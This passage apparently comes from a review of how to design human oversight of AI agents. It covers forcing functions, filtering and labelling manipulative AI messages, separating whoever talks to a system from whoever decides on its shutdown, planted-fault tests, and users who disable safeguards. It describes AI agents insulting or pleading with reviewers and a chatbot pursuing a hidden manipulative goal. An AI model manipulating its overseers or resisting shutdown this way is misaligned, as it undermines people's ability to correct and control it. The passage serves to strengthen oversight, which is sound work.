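Another way to break the habit of agreeing is to make people think before they can accept a recommendation. In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of doing this in a meal-planning task. Participants had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates in photographed meals. A simulated AI identified that ingredient correctly 75% of the time. Some people saw its suggestion and explanation immediately. Others had to decide for themselves first, wait 30 seconds, or click to see the suggestion.

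| Picked the right ingredient to replace | When the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 49% | 42% |
| Suggestion shown immediately | 8% | 56% |
| One of the three forcing designs | 27% | 57% |

When the AI was wrong, the forcing designs more than tripled the share of correct answers, but people using them still did much worse than people without any AI. Forcing made no significant difference overall, but it may still be worthwhile for an overseer, whose job is to catch the AI's mistakes.

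Participants rated the forcing designs as more complex. They were also slightly less keen to use them, but the difference in keenness was not statistically significant. Participants who liked their system more tended to do worse when the AI was wrong, so a company that chooses an approval screen by asking users which one they prefer could end up with the least protective one. The forcing designs also helped people who enjoy effortful thinking more than people who don't.

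The study took about 15 minutes, and the AI was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Buçinca and colleagues did not test whether the designs still work on a tired person's hundredth decision, when the AI is rarely wrong. Reviewers who are made to wait 30 seconds could get into the habit of checking their phones and then clicking "approve". It makes sense to save forced thinking for the few decisions where a mistake would be serious.

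### Keeping provocation away from the decision

If an agent insults or pleads with a reviewer, the reviewer can put off the decision. Delay gives anger time to fade and lets the reviewer ask a colleague. Waiting does little harm when the request is for a faster way to draw charts, but it is no use if the agent is already doing damage.

Communicating with the AI in writing also helps, because nobody has to answer a plea on the spot. A filter could then give the decision-maker only the facts, the proposed action and its likely effects. But the filter may remove something important, such as a sign of real distress or the detail that makes a request suspicious. The original messages should stay on file, and someone other than the decision-maker should compare them with the filtered versions from time to time.

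*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) tested labelling manipulation instead of removing it. 488 people asked for advice from a chatbot with a harmful hidden goal. For some of them, the screen named each manipulative tactic, highlighted the words involved, and explained the hidden goal. Their beliefs moved 78% less towards that goal than those of people who saw no labels.

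Much of this effect may have come through reasoning, because anyone who learns that an adviser has a hidden goal has good grounds to discount the advice, however calm they are. An experiment testing whether naming a guilt trip weakens the guilt would have to label the tactic without revealing the goal. The chatbot was also always manipulative, so the study could not test whether the warning would make people distrust an honest one. Smith and colleagues warn that badly calibrated warnings can make people too sceptical, which might lead an overseer to dismiss an urgent and truthful request.

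#### Separating the talker from the decider

A company can also have one person talk to the AI system and another decide what it may do. The first asks questions and writes a short report, and the second never talks to the system. Someone who has grown fond of a chatbot over a year would then not have to decide whether to shut it down.

No known experiment has tested this arrangement on overseers. Its weak point is the report, because a person who pities the system may describe its case too generously, and someone it has insulted may leave out its best argument. Requiring a fixed set of questions would help, as would letting the decider ask for the relevant records. The company also has to pay two people, so the arrangement suits shutdowns and releases better than everyday approvals.

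Mitchell and colleagues propose a different separation, in which the overseer doesn't benefit from approving the AI's work. Most programmers who use agents can't meet this condition, because they want the task finished. A colleague with no deadline can refuse more easily.

### Surveillance, gaming and switched-off safeguards

Planting faults and recording reading time also put reviewers under surveillance, and a reviewer who fears for their job might refuse anything uncertain. *Influence of being videotaped on the prevalence effect during visual search* cites evidence that people change their decision criterion to avoid mistakes when someone is watching. Being watched might therefore improve detection, but that would not justify filming reviewers all day.

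There are often too few planted faults to judge individual reviewers fairly. One a week gives about 50 a year. A reviewer who catches 40 of them scores 80%, but their true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 67% to 89%. Pooling the results of 20 such reviewers gives the team's rate to within about 2.5 percentage points. A company could therefore keep only the team's figures to check whether its oversight works, and tell each reviewer privately about their own misses. The drawback is that the company would not know which reviewers need help.

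Mitchell and colleagues suggest responding to missed faults with a break, a change of task or retraining. That seems better than punishment, as long as taking the break doesn't count against anyone.

People can game even a test that uses planted faults. Reviewers may warn each other, and managers who want good results may plant easy faults. Someone outside the team should choose the faults and change them often. This makes the test more expensive, and it still won't show how reviewers would handle a danger that nobody has thought of.

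In practice, people switch off safeguards that annoy them, as users did in many of the cases in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*. Suppose a strict safeguard stops 90% of harmful actions, but 40% of users turn it off. If users are otherwise alike, it stops 54% of harmful actions overall. If a milder safeguard stops only 70% but just 10% of users turn it off, it stops 63% overall.

One response is to use friction only where it matters most. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that permission prompts could show whether the user can undo an action, so that people can save their attention for those they can't. It also warns software makers against treating repeated clicks on "allow" as a wish to automate the decision, since people may be tired or under pressure to deliver. A system that learned from clicks made in that state would make the permission permanent.

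Companies can also limit how much of a safeguard each user can remove. Anthropic's automatic mode suspends users' standing rules broad enough to let the agent run almost any code. Some users will switch to another mode, where those rules apply again.
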